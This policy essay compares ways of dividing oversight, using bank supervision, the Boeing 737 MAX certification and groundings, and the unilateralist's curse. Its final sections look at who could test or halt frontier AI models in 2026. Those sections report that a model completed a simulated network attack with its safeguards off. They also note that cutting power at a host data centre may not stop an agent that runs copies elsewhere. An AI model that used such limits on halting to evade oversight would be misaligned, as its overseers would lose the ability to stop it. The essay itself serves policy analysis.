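Cutting off funding to a foreign laboratory protects the United States less than refusing a foreign bank protects a host country. The host avoids the risks of a local branch, but a virus that escaped from the laboratory could still reach America, no matter who had paid for the work. Withdrawing also gives up any access the grant provided. In Wuhan, the grant provided so little access that the loss was probably small, but with a more open partner, access could matter more than the money.

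### Rights to secure before relying on a partner

A government should start collecting copies of a partner's records before it suspects anything. If the copies arrive every month, a missing delivery is an early warning, and the partner can't later take the archive away, as BCCI did. Orland should receive the raw recordings from Tessen's radar as the crews make them, and store them in Orland. Since records can be false, Orland should also check a sample against something Tessen doesn't control, for example by seeing whether ships in Orland's satellite pictures appear in the radar log.

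Inspection on site catches what nobody writes down. Suppose Tessen's watch station is empty one night in ten. The chance that at least one of n unannounced visits finds it empty is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

Seven visits have about an even chance of finding the problem, and 22 have about a 90 percent chance. If Tessen hears about each visit beforehand, no number is enough. The visits also have to cover every site at once. John Heimann, a former American bank regulator quoted in *The Regulators*, described owners who moved assets between banks under different supervisors to improve their examination results, until the agencies coordinated their examinations. If Tessen has two watch stations and one good crew, Orland should send inspectors to both stations on the same night.

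The power to act on suspicion matters because proof usually comes late. If a needless intervention does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real problem does 20, a supervisor should step in whenever the probability p of a real problem satisfies

20p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Supervisors often wait for much more than that, and they have a reason. Closing a healthy bank can destroy it, and if a needless closure does 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 1/3. The way round this is to have milder measures available. A ban on new deposits would have done little harm to Landsbanki if it had been sound, and it would have kept many savers out of Icesave after the run in early 2008. Agreements should list such measures and say who may use them, since NIH's experience in 2020 shows how easily an improvised one falls apart. Orland could reserve the right to put its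 own crew in Tessen's watch station for a month without having to prove neglect.

A partner's ability to pay for its mistakes is the easiest of these things to check, because it takes only a published balance sheet and some arithmetic. If the partner clearly couldn't pay, the relying state can ask it to keep assets where that state can claim them. American law does this for foreign banks. According to a Bank for International Settlements study of BCCI's liquidation, a failed branch's creditors in the United States have first claim on its assets there, whereas Britain and Luxembourg treat the bank as a single entity. Local depositors gain from the American rule, but depositors elsewhere lose the same amount, so the rule makes the bank safer only if it also discourages the bank from taking risks.

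Orland could ask Tessen to keep enough money in an Orland bank to replace a ferry sunk by one of Tessen's stray mines. Tessen could afford that, but not a deposit large enough to cover the loss of Orland's ports, so Orland would have to rely on its recordings and night visits for that danger.

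## Dividing oversight among developers, home states and host states

Recordings and night visits would help Orland check Tessen's work, but Orland would still depend on one partner to notice the danger. A major power can instead spread oversight among several parties and let each of them stop a dangerous activity. Civil aviation works roughly this way. An aircraft developer, such as Boeing, tests its own design, and a regulator in the developer's home state certifies it. Regulators in the host states, where airlines fly the aircraft, can ban it from their airspace.

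### One partner or three overseers

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; journal version 1986) studied how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes when everyone in it sometimes judges wrongly. In its "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if two bureaus approve it in turn, while in its "polyarchy", approval by either of two firms is enough. If each approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p), which is higher unless p is 0 or 1. The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

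A rule that any overseer may halt a product works like the hierarchy, because the product survives only if every overseer passes it. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each overseer halts a dangerous product with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.1, and that their errors are independent. With three overseers, the chance that a dangerous product passes them all is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. The chance that at least one of them wrongly halts a safe product is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

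| Who can halt a product | Dangers missed | Safe products wrongly halted | Misses per 1,000 products | Wrongful halts per 1,000 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partner | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 99 |
| Any of three overseers | 2.7% | 27% | 0.3 | 268 |
| A majority of three | 22% | 2.8% | 2.2 | 28 |
| All three together | 66% | 0.1% | 6.6 | 1 |

The last two columns assume that 1 percent of products are dangerous. At that rate, moving from one partner to "any may halt" avoids about 2.7 misses and adds about 169 wrongful halts per 1,000 products, so it is worthwhile when a missed danger does more than about 62 times as much harm as a wrongful halt.

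That comparison leaves out the majority rule, which makes fewer errors of both kinds than the single partner. "Any may halt" does better than a majority only when a missed danger does more than about 127 times the harm of a wrongful halt. The two rules differ only when exactly one overseer objects, which happens with 24.3 percent of safe products and 18.9 percent of dangerous ones. A product that draws one objection and two approvals is therefore slightly less likely to be dangerous than a product nobody has examined, and halting it makes sense only if the danger would be very harmful. At the strait, where a missed attack did 200 times the harm of a needless closure, one objection would be enough to justify closing it.

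*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the level of agreement a committee needs as a design choice. That choice depends on the balance between two errors, accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. The best committee size also depends on the cost of each extra evaluation.

### Overseers who rely on the same flawed data

Independent errors do most of the work in the example. A common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes several overseers fail together, can undo much of the benefit. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all three overseers rely on the same flawed data, and that a dangerous product then looks safe to everyone. "Any may halt" now misses

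0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.22

or 22 percent of dangers, about eight times as many as before. One partner relying on the same data misses 44 percent. Three overseers are still better than one, but a regulator that expected them to miss 2.7 percent would be badly mistaken.

Increasing the number of overseers from three to ten would reduce missed dangers only from 22 to 20 percent, and the ten would wrongly halt 65 percent of safe products. If one of the original three instead collected its own data and so avoided the shared fault, misses would fall to about 8 percent, provided that overseer could halt the product alone. Under a majority rule, the two overseers with flawed data would outvote it, and misses would stay at 37 percent.

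### Why spreading the power to start has the opposite effect

Suppose the same three overseers could each release a product instead of halting it. They are just as skilled and well-meaning, and each still mistakes a dangerous product for a safe one 30 percent of the time. A dangerous product now stays off the market only if all three refuse to release it, which has a probability of 0.7³, or 34 percent. It is released the other 66 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent when any of them could halt it.

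Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic one goes ahead and everyone's temperature drops. If each party has a probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful action is worthwhile, and there are N of them, the chance that at least one acts is

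1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In the model, each party's estimate of the action's value contains a random error. When the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a lone party wrongly acts about 16 percent of the time, but at least one of four parties does so about half the time. Although no party is selfish, the group errs more often because its most optimistic member decides for everyone.

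One remedy is for each party to demand stronger evidence before acting, and the evidence required increases quickly with the size of the group. Another is a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would keep the group from making more mistakes than one person would. By this argument, if several allies could each start a dangerous action on their own, delegating the decision to just one of them would be safer, and requiring a majority would be safer still.

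By the same mathematics, too few actions go ahead when any member can block them, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. The 27 percent of wrongful halts in the table are an example. Spreading the power to stop is therefore worthwhile only when wrongful halts do comparatively little harm.

A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted without society's consent have often done much good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might look poor when tested against history. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse merely offset that pressure. The objection has less force for a danger that could do permanent harm, because many successful gambles can't make up for losing the ports.

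Starting an action can also prevent a danger rather than create one. Closing the strait is protective, so if three allies along the coast could each close it, fewer attacks would get through. At Srebrenica, NATO and the UN could each block air strikes meant to protect the town, so dividing authority made a failure to act more likely. A government should therefore work out which position does less harm if the judgement is wrong, such as an aircraft on the ground or a strait full of mines. Each overseer should be able to bring about that position alone, and reversing it should require wider agreement.

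### How the 737 MAX passed its checks

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor had triggered MCAS repeatedly.

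American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The most detailed technical account of how this worked is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that held this authority. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and covered five Boeing aircraft families.

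The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the project's certification plans to Boeing's organisation, and delegated more as work went on. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too. The panel thought FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Regulators in most countries use delegation, and the panel concluded that the amount of it need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. In this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had designed the software for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low-speed flight and made it much more aggressive. It did not update some certification documents to reflect the change, and it scattered the description of MCAS across several documents. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were making decisions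 for the FAA, and company procedures that discouraged them from taking concerns directly to FAA engineers.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes the crashes partly to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and describes the agency as a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) highlights the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report without Republican co-authors, but drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The technical panel, which included FAA staff, used milder language but also found weak supervision and pressure on the people doing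 the checking.

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. That may well be true, but it is a poor defence because, as the technical panel warned, an aircraft can meet every regulation and still be unsafe when its systems interact in ways nobody foresaw.

Unlike the three overseers in the example, the groups that worked on the MAX each looked at only part of the aircraft. The FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand MCAS, partly because the description of it was removed from the draft pilots' manual after a decision in early 2016. Misses fall from 30 to 2.7 percent only when each overseer examines the whole product. If each examines a different third, only one can catch a given fault, and perhaps none can catch a fault in how the parts interact.

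### How much foreign regulators relied on the FAA

Foreign regulators could have rejected the MAX. The European Union's aviation agency approved it in 2017, and other countries let their airlines buy it. But foreign authorities usually rely on the home state's regulator for much of the technical work, so many governments had in effect delegated to the United States the job of deciding whether the plane was safe. The FAA's own engineers could not easily find some information about MCAS in the documents, so that information was unlikely to reach regulators who relied on the FAA.

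They also inherited American assumptions. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond immediately when the aircraft became hard to control. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that neither crew appeared to have done so, and that the assumption made no allowance for different training standards abroad. American airlines could hire only pilots with 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries let co-pilots start with much less. This doesn't prove that inexperience caused either crash, since the crews faced several alarms at once and the panel criticised the assumptions behind the design. But a host state still has reason to repeat some of a home state's tests under its own conditions.

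Brazil's regulator did some independent checking. Journalists later found that it had required airlines to teach pilots about MCAS, which the FAA had not done. Brazil did not block the aircraft, and its finding did not change practice elsewhere. An overseer with its own information is much less useful if its actions and warnings have no effect outside its borders.

### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

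On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond if the aircraft's trim system ran out of control. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

An FAA analysis from the following month estimated that without a fix, the MAX would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, assuming that the fleet would eventually reach about 4,800 aircraft and fly for several decades. The analysis became public at a House hearing in December 2019. The House Transportation Committee's report covers this in a chapter that includes a section headed "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

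By the FAA's own arithmetic, its decision was less reckless than the total of 15 projected crashes suggests. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were flying by March 2019, about 8 percent of the expected fleet. Their share of the 15 crashes would be about 1.2 over 30 to 45 years, or roughly a 3 to 4 percent chance of a crash in any one year. If a software fix took less than a year, officials could regard the interim risk as small.

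The second crash came after just over four months. This rough calculation puts the chance of a crash in that time at only 1 to 1.5 percent. The FAA may have been unlucky, but its estimate was more likely too low. The estimate depended heavily on how many crews would respond correctly, and the Lion Air crash had just given reason to doubt that they would.

The FAA also had earlier evidence that new instructions might not work. After a Helios Airways 737 lost cabin pressure and crashed in 2005, the agency required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a particular horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later aboard a 737 when the horn sounded, and the crew didn't put on their masks. The technical panel suggested that crews rehearse such instructions in preflight briefings. It also recommended that, after a fatal crash, the FAA consider tolerating only 10 to 25 percent of the risk it normally would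 while waiting for a fix.

A foreign government might reasonably have accepted less risk than the FAA did, but it would have needed the estimate to decide. The panel noted that other authorities relied on the home state to act in their interest, while the home state applied its own risk tolerance. International rules on accident investigations also limited what the FAA could tell them. No country grounded the MAX in its own airspace during the four months between the crashes, though any could have. A regulator that trusted the FAA's judgement had little other basis for deciding differently.

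### Who grounded the aircraft, and when

The Ethiopian crash gave every regulator the same new fact, which it could act on without the FAA's help.

| Date in March 2019 | What governments did |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China ordered its airlines to ground their 96 aircraft, and Indonesia followed about nine hours later. The FAA affirmed that the MAX was fit to fly. |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, India and the European Union, among others, suspended flights. |
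| 13 March | Canada banned the aircraft, and the United States followed later that day. |

The European agency cited the similarities between the crashes and how unusual it was for such a new aircraft to have two fatal accidents in under six months. It also gave its lack of direct access to the investigation as a reason for caution. The FAA instead responded to missing evidence by waiting for something that justified a grounding. Canada's transport minister said on 12 March that he would board a MAX himself, but changed his mind the next day after receiving new information. American officials likewise cited new evidence linking the two crashes.

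The host states halted the aircraft two days before the home state did, which is what the "any may halt" rule should achieve. But China's order protected only people on Chinese aircraft or in Chinese airspace. American, Southwest and United Airlines kept flying their 72 aircraft until the FAA acted. A national ban works when a product endangers only people in the place where it is used. If one crash anywhere could have harmed every country, everyone would have remained at risk until the last regulator acted.

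The bans came in quick succession, and officials who hesitated faced questions about why their neighbours had already acted, so the bans shouldn't be counted as dozens of independent judgments. Some observers suspected that China also had a political motive, because it was in a trade dispute with the United States. Even if it did, the aircraft was dangerous, and an overseer whose incentives differ from the FAA's may act when the FAA won't.

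### Europe and Canada check for themselves

The FAA cleared the MAX to return on 18 November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. This time its approval did not settle whether the plane could fly abroad. Europe and Canada had conducted their own reviews and test flights. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* had described the technical panel's findings as a blow to the agency's long-standing primacy among regulators.

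The European agency let the MAX fly again on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Canada had done so a week before Europe. Both added a procedure that let pilots silence the control-shaking stall warning when it went off by mistake, so that it would not distract them. Europe also temporarily barred the use of the autopilot for certain high-precision landings, and Boeing agreed to work on making the aircraft more resistant to sensor failures.

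These additions were useful, but the FAA had already made Boeing change the design substantially. They are modest evidence for duplicate review, because nobody can show that the American conditions alone would have led to another crash. Airlines in Europe and Canada may have lost about two months of flying. But regulators who had once relied heavily on the FAA now had their own test results, so a future American mistake would be less likely to mislead all of them.

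### Objections to dividing oversight

Having several overseers may slow decisions. Sah and Stiglitz mention that committees take up working hours, and China's airlines did not resume MAX flights until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA cleared the plane. But delay mostly affects approvals and restarts. When any overseer may halt a product alone, the halt comes as soon as the fastest one acts. Requiring a joint vote before every halt would lose this speed, so it is better to let one overseer halt at once and have the others vote afterwards on whether the halt should continue.

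Blurred responsibility is harder to deal with. An overseer who expects someone else to catch a fault may look less carefully, as BCCI's supervisors did. Sah and Stiglitz find a milder version of this even among bureaus that do their jobs properly. When two bureaus must both approve a project, the best standard for each is looser than the best standard for a firm deciding independently, because the other also checks.

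Each of the three overseers in the example could become lax enough for its detection rate to fall from 70 percent to about 33 percent before the three together missed as many dangers as the single partner, since 0.67³ is about 0.3. This assumes that each overseer still examines the whole product and that their errors remain independent. Governments can also make one authority, normally the home state's, responsible for the full safety file, while host states keep the power to halt. A host that approves a product should have to name the tests it ran itself and the findings it copied, which would show how many separate checks were made.

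Duplicate oversight also takes more experts. The FAA's Boeing office was already short of experienced engineers, and dividing a staff like that among three countries could leave all three incompetent. Suppose one well-staffed partner could catch 95 percent of dangers and wrongly halt only 5 percent of safe products. Three ordinary overseers, any of whom may halt a product, would still miss fewer dangers if their errors were independent, but the improvement would justify the extra halts only if a miss did more than about 950 times as much harm as a wrongful halt. With the 20 percent chance of shared bad data, the strong partner would miss 24 percent of dangers and the three overseers 22 percent, so the gain would be small. In that situation the overseers should pool their experts for routine work and use what remains for a few tests of their own.

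Some host states will be weak, and a developer or a powerful neighbour may capture others. How this affects oversight depends on the rule for halting a product. The next table gives dangers missed first and safe products wrongly halted second, assuming that errors are independent and two overseers work normally.

| What the third overseer does | Any may halt | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 2.7% and 27% | 22% and 2.8% |
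| Never halts anything | 9% and 19% | 51% and 1% |
| Always halts | 0% and 100% | 9% and 19% |

If any overseer may halt, a captured one that approves everything does limited damage, because either of the other two can still halt. Under majority rule, it makes the group miss more dangers than a single honest partner would. An overseer that halts everything, perhaps to extract a trade concession, can paralyse a system in which any member may halt, but under majority rule the other two can overrule it.

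A time limit makes the power to halt a product harder to abuse while keeping the protection against capture. Suppose a halt by a single overseer lapses after two weeks unless that overseer publishes evidence and persuades one other to join. A host state seeking leverage could then delay the product but not block it indefinitely. The limit has to allow enough time for testing. If two weeks is too short to examine the evidence, a dangerous product could be released when the halt lapses.

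Developers may also move to the most permissive country. Bostrom and colleagues observe that when each group obeys only its own national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. If each government independently has a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, and a developer can choose among ten of them, the chance that at least one approves it is 97 percent.

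Host states can partly offset weak oversight by a home state by controlling access to their markets. An aircraft maker could move its headquarters to a country with lax regulation, but its aircraft would still need permission to fly in Europe, China and the United States, and few airlines would buy an aircraft that could not land there. Host states can also refuse products from a country whose regulator they consider inadequate, as the Basel Committee allowed for banks in 1992. States with large markets can threaten this more credibly than those with small ones, which may need to act together.

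Closing its market does not protect a country from harm that crosses borders, such as an escaped virus. If a firm in a country with lax rules built drifting mines that currents carried to the strait, Orland and Tessen would need that country to grant them the right to inspect the factory and halt production.

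## Who can decide what about frontier AI at the end of 2026

Frontier AI models, the most capable systems at any given time, raise the same difficulty as the drifting mines, because a model that can break into computer networks can do so in places that have never dealt with its developer. Most frontier models are American. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin cite a Stanford count of 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from Britain. Other governments therefore depend on American companies and the US government for much of what they know about the models and for most of the ways to stop them.

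| Party | What it can find out | What it can decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Everything their own tests and logs reveal | Whether to train, release, restrict or switch off a model | Orders and pressure from the home state |
| United States (home state) | What developers share before release, mostly by agreement | Whether foreigners may use a model, through export controls | Its pre-release review covers only closed models |
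| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | What developers choose to share | Nothing about a model's release | Developers can withhold a model |
| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself if it opens an evaluation | Whether a model may stay on the EU market | It has no power over use elsewhere |
| States that host data centres | What local law and contracts let them inspect | Whether a site on their territory keeps running | The developer can run copies elsewhere |
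| States that suffer an incident | What they detect or what someone tells them | How to investigate and respond under their own law | They can act only after the harm |

### Testing without deciding

AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, is part of a government department. Leading developers voluntarily let it test models before release. It has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and giving it that power would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

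AISI's best-known result of 2026 shows that a test alone settles little. AISI spent five months building its hardest test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a simulated company network called "Zero Energy" that held valuable research. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and the model ran without its usual safeguards, so a real attack on a well-guarded company would be harder. AISI nevertheless thought the test understated what the model could do.

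AISI published this on 1 December. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the attack used about $50 of computing and that OpenAI had put the model on sale two weeks earlier. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the version on sale had stricter safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI itself judged whether those safeguards were adequate, and they may well be. AISI could inform the prime minister, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could urge organisations to disconnect from the internet anything that didn't need it, but neither could make OpenAI delay the release.

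A tester without authority is still useful if someone with authority listens. Suppose, as in the earlier example of three overseers, that an American reviewer misses 30 percent of dangerous models and AISI would independently catch 70 percent of those. If the developer or the American government acts on a share q of AISI's warnings, the share of dangerous models that get through is

0.3 × (1 − 0.7q)

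This is 9 percent when q is 1, the same as if AISI could halt a model itself. It rises to 19.5 percent when q is 1/2 and to 30 percent if AISI never sees the model. Access and influence therefore matter about equally, and Britain could not guarantee either in 2026.

### How Washington took two models offline in June

In June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Cumhuriyet's *İddia* reports that on 13 June, days after the release, the American government barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using the models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone, including Americans. A member of the Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes' notice. That was probably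 too little time to work out which of its users were foreign.

American officials had reason to be alarmed. The Turkish report quotes an unnamed official who told the Associated Press that, in a joint test with American intelligence agencies, Mythos had found weaknesses within hours in systems holding highly sensitive information. The official added that finding a weakness was different from breaking in. But two days before the ban, Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems.

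The evidence that immediately prompted the order, a third party's research paper, was harder for outsiders to judge. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had asked to assess the paper, said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. She thought the order would hamper defenders without slowing attackers. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes an open letter with 42 signatures that made a similar case. The signatories accepted that the models could find and exploit software flaws, but said that other models could too and that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind.

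Many signatories worked for security and technology companies that had a use for the models, so they weren't neutral. But measurements by the AI Security Institute (AISI) support what they said about the Chinese models. AISI reports on its website that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Halting one closed model can therefore give people only a few months to repair systems, unless open-weight development slows too.

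Britain had tested both models but had no say over the order. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who saw "zero chance" of one, and reports that officials expected any relief to apply to all countries together. The restrictions lasted about two and a half weeks.

Host states had grounded the 737 MAX before its home state did. In June 2026, Anthropic's home state acted first, and its order stopped the models everywhere because Anthropic ran them centrally. Central control makes a halt quick and complete, which is valuable if the danger is real. It also means foreign hospitals and banks that use a model to find flaws in their software lose it at the same moment, on evidence their governments may not have seen.

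### How voluntary the American review is

Meanwhile, the government had been building a gentler process. In May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promised a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order also ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime.

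Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*), though its executives remarked that the voluntary framework did not exist yet (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). OpenAI could have refused, but two weeks earlier Washington had shown that it could act against a company's newest product within an afternoon.

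By August the government's role had grown. On 4 August it met technology companies to settle a review process that would cover only closed models, which are tightly controlled by their developers. It was unclear whether the details would ever be public (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026)). Anthropic and OpenAI also run programmes that give selected organisations early access to their strongest models. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government now decided who could join these programmes, while the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Both accounts can be true if the companies still have formal authority over invitations but have lost some real authority because they no longer feel free to invite whom they like.

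On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord commits the companies to finding and fixing security problems but doesn't require them to tell a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. It is unclear how binding that is, since Lee and Hedlin write that the task force isn't a regulator and that no federal law requires such reports.

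The United States also spends less on its specialist testers than Britain does. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre at $15 million, and AISI's at almost $90 million. American intelligence agencies test models too, as they did with Mythos, so the comparison understates what the United States can do. It still suggests that the American government, which has the power to stop a model, would gain from AISI's help.

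### The hold on British testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026, and did not give it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations had received the model. Anthropic gave no public reason at first, and British officials worried about a wider turn to protectionism among American companies.

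On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and justified the policy by saying "because they're American companies".

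The same official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the minister's statement that AISI had Mythos and Fable before their release, unless American reviewers had finished with them first. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in early September. The policy may therefore have been newer than the official implied, or officials may have applied it unevenly.

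It is also uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, because the date of the request is not public. But Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to domestic and international partners, so it was probably following the government's wishes.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee in September that his staff still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, citing GPT-6 Astra (Mint). The record for other models from that month is less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, but the reports clearly identify only Mythos 5.1 as withheld.

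On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, as the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied it to do (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). The British government confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took the change as a sign that the administration was softening towards international AI safety work. By December AISI had tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the access was working again, at least with OpenAI.

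Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the hold probably lasted longer. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days when The Telegraph published its story. Permission to share a model doesn't oblige a developer to share it, so the reversal alone doesn't establish whether or when AISI received Mythos 5.1.

The American request was sensible, because a model that finds flaws in government systems within hours is dangerous to share before those flaws are fixed, and each foreign tester gives spies another place to steal information about it. But British systems had flaws too. If a developer shares a model 30 days before release and the American review takes 25 days, AISI has five days to test it and warn British organisations. If the review takes all 30 days, AISI starts testing on the day of release. Washington could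 have given both countries the full 30 days by asking their testers to start together and agree on how to protect their findings.

Asked whether the restored access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026)). Britain had been in a similarly weak position when Truman promised to consult Attlee about the atomic bomb. Narayan had more to offer in return, because AISI's testing also helps the United States, which may be why his lobbying succeeded where Starmer's apparently had not.

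### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission legal powers that AISI lacks. These powers cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers have heavier duties for models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

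The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can then request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that ignores such a request, or refuses access for an evaluation, faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

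These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. On paper, the Commission therefore has information rights and stop authority, and it didn't need Washington to grant them because it controls entry to a large market. American officials can't cancel the Act as easily as they can ask a company not to send a model to London.

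The Commission's powers are limited in ways that matter for a shared danger. They centre on models that developers place on the European market, so the Commission has much less power over a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. They exclude systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Moving from a request for documents to an order also takes time, whereas the June export order took effect within hours. Withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop a criminal in another country from using it against a European hospital.

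The Commission also cannot require a company to keep supplying a model. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, European users lost access along with everyone else. The Commission can keep a model out of the EU market, but it cannot overrule a home state that halts one.

### States that host the data centres

American developers increasingly run their models abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42, an Emirati company, was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. Its advanced chips needed American export licences.

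A state in the UAE's position has physical power over the site, since its police can enter the buildings and its grid operator can cut the electricity. It is like Tessen guarding Orland's mines without the devices that arm them. If the developer has encrypted the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, holding the chips doesn't let the government use the model. An inspector could count the chips and measure the power they draw, but would need the operator's logs to learn whether they were being used to answer customers' questions or to probe a foreign network.

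Cutting the power is also a weak form of stop authority. If a host has a tenth of the computing capacity a developer uses to run a model, switching it off leaves the other nine-tenths running, and the developer can move its most important work there. Even a host with most of the capacity could only make the service slower or scarcer. If the danger is an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into other people's computers, a few chips elsewhere may be enough to keep it going.

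A host has more influence during training, when thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. If a developer trains a model at a single site, a power cut there stops the work, at least until the developer can resume from a saved copy elsewhere. A developer worried about this would train at home and use foreign sites mainly to serve customers, which would leave the host with less control.

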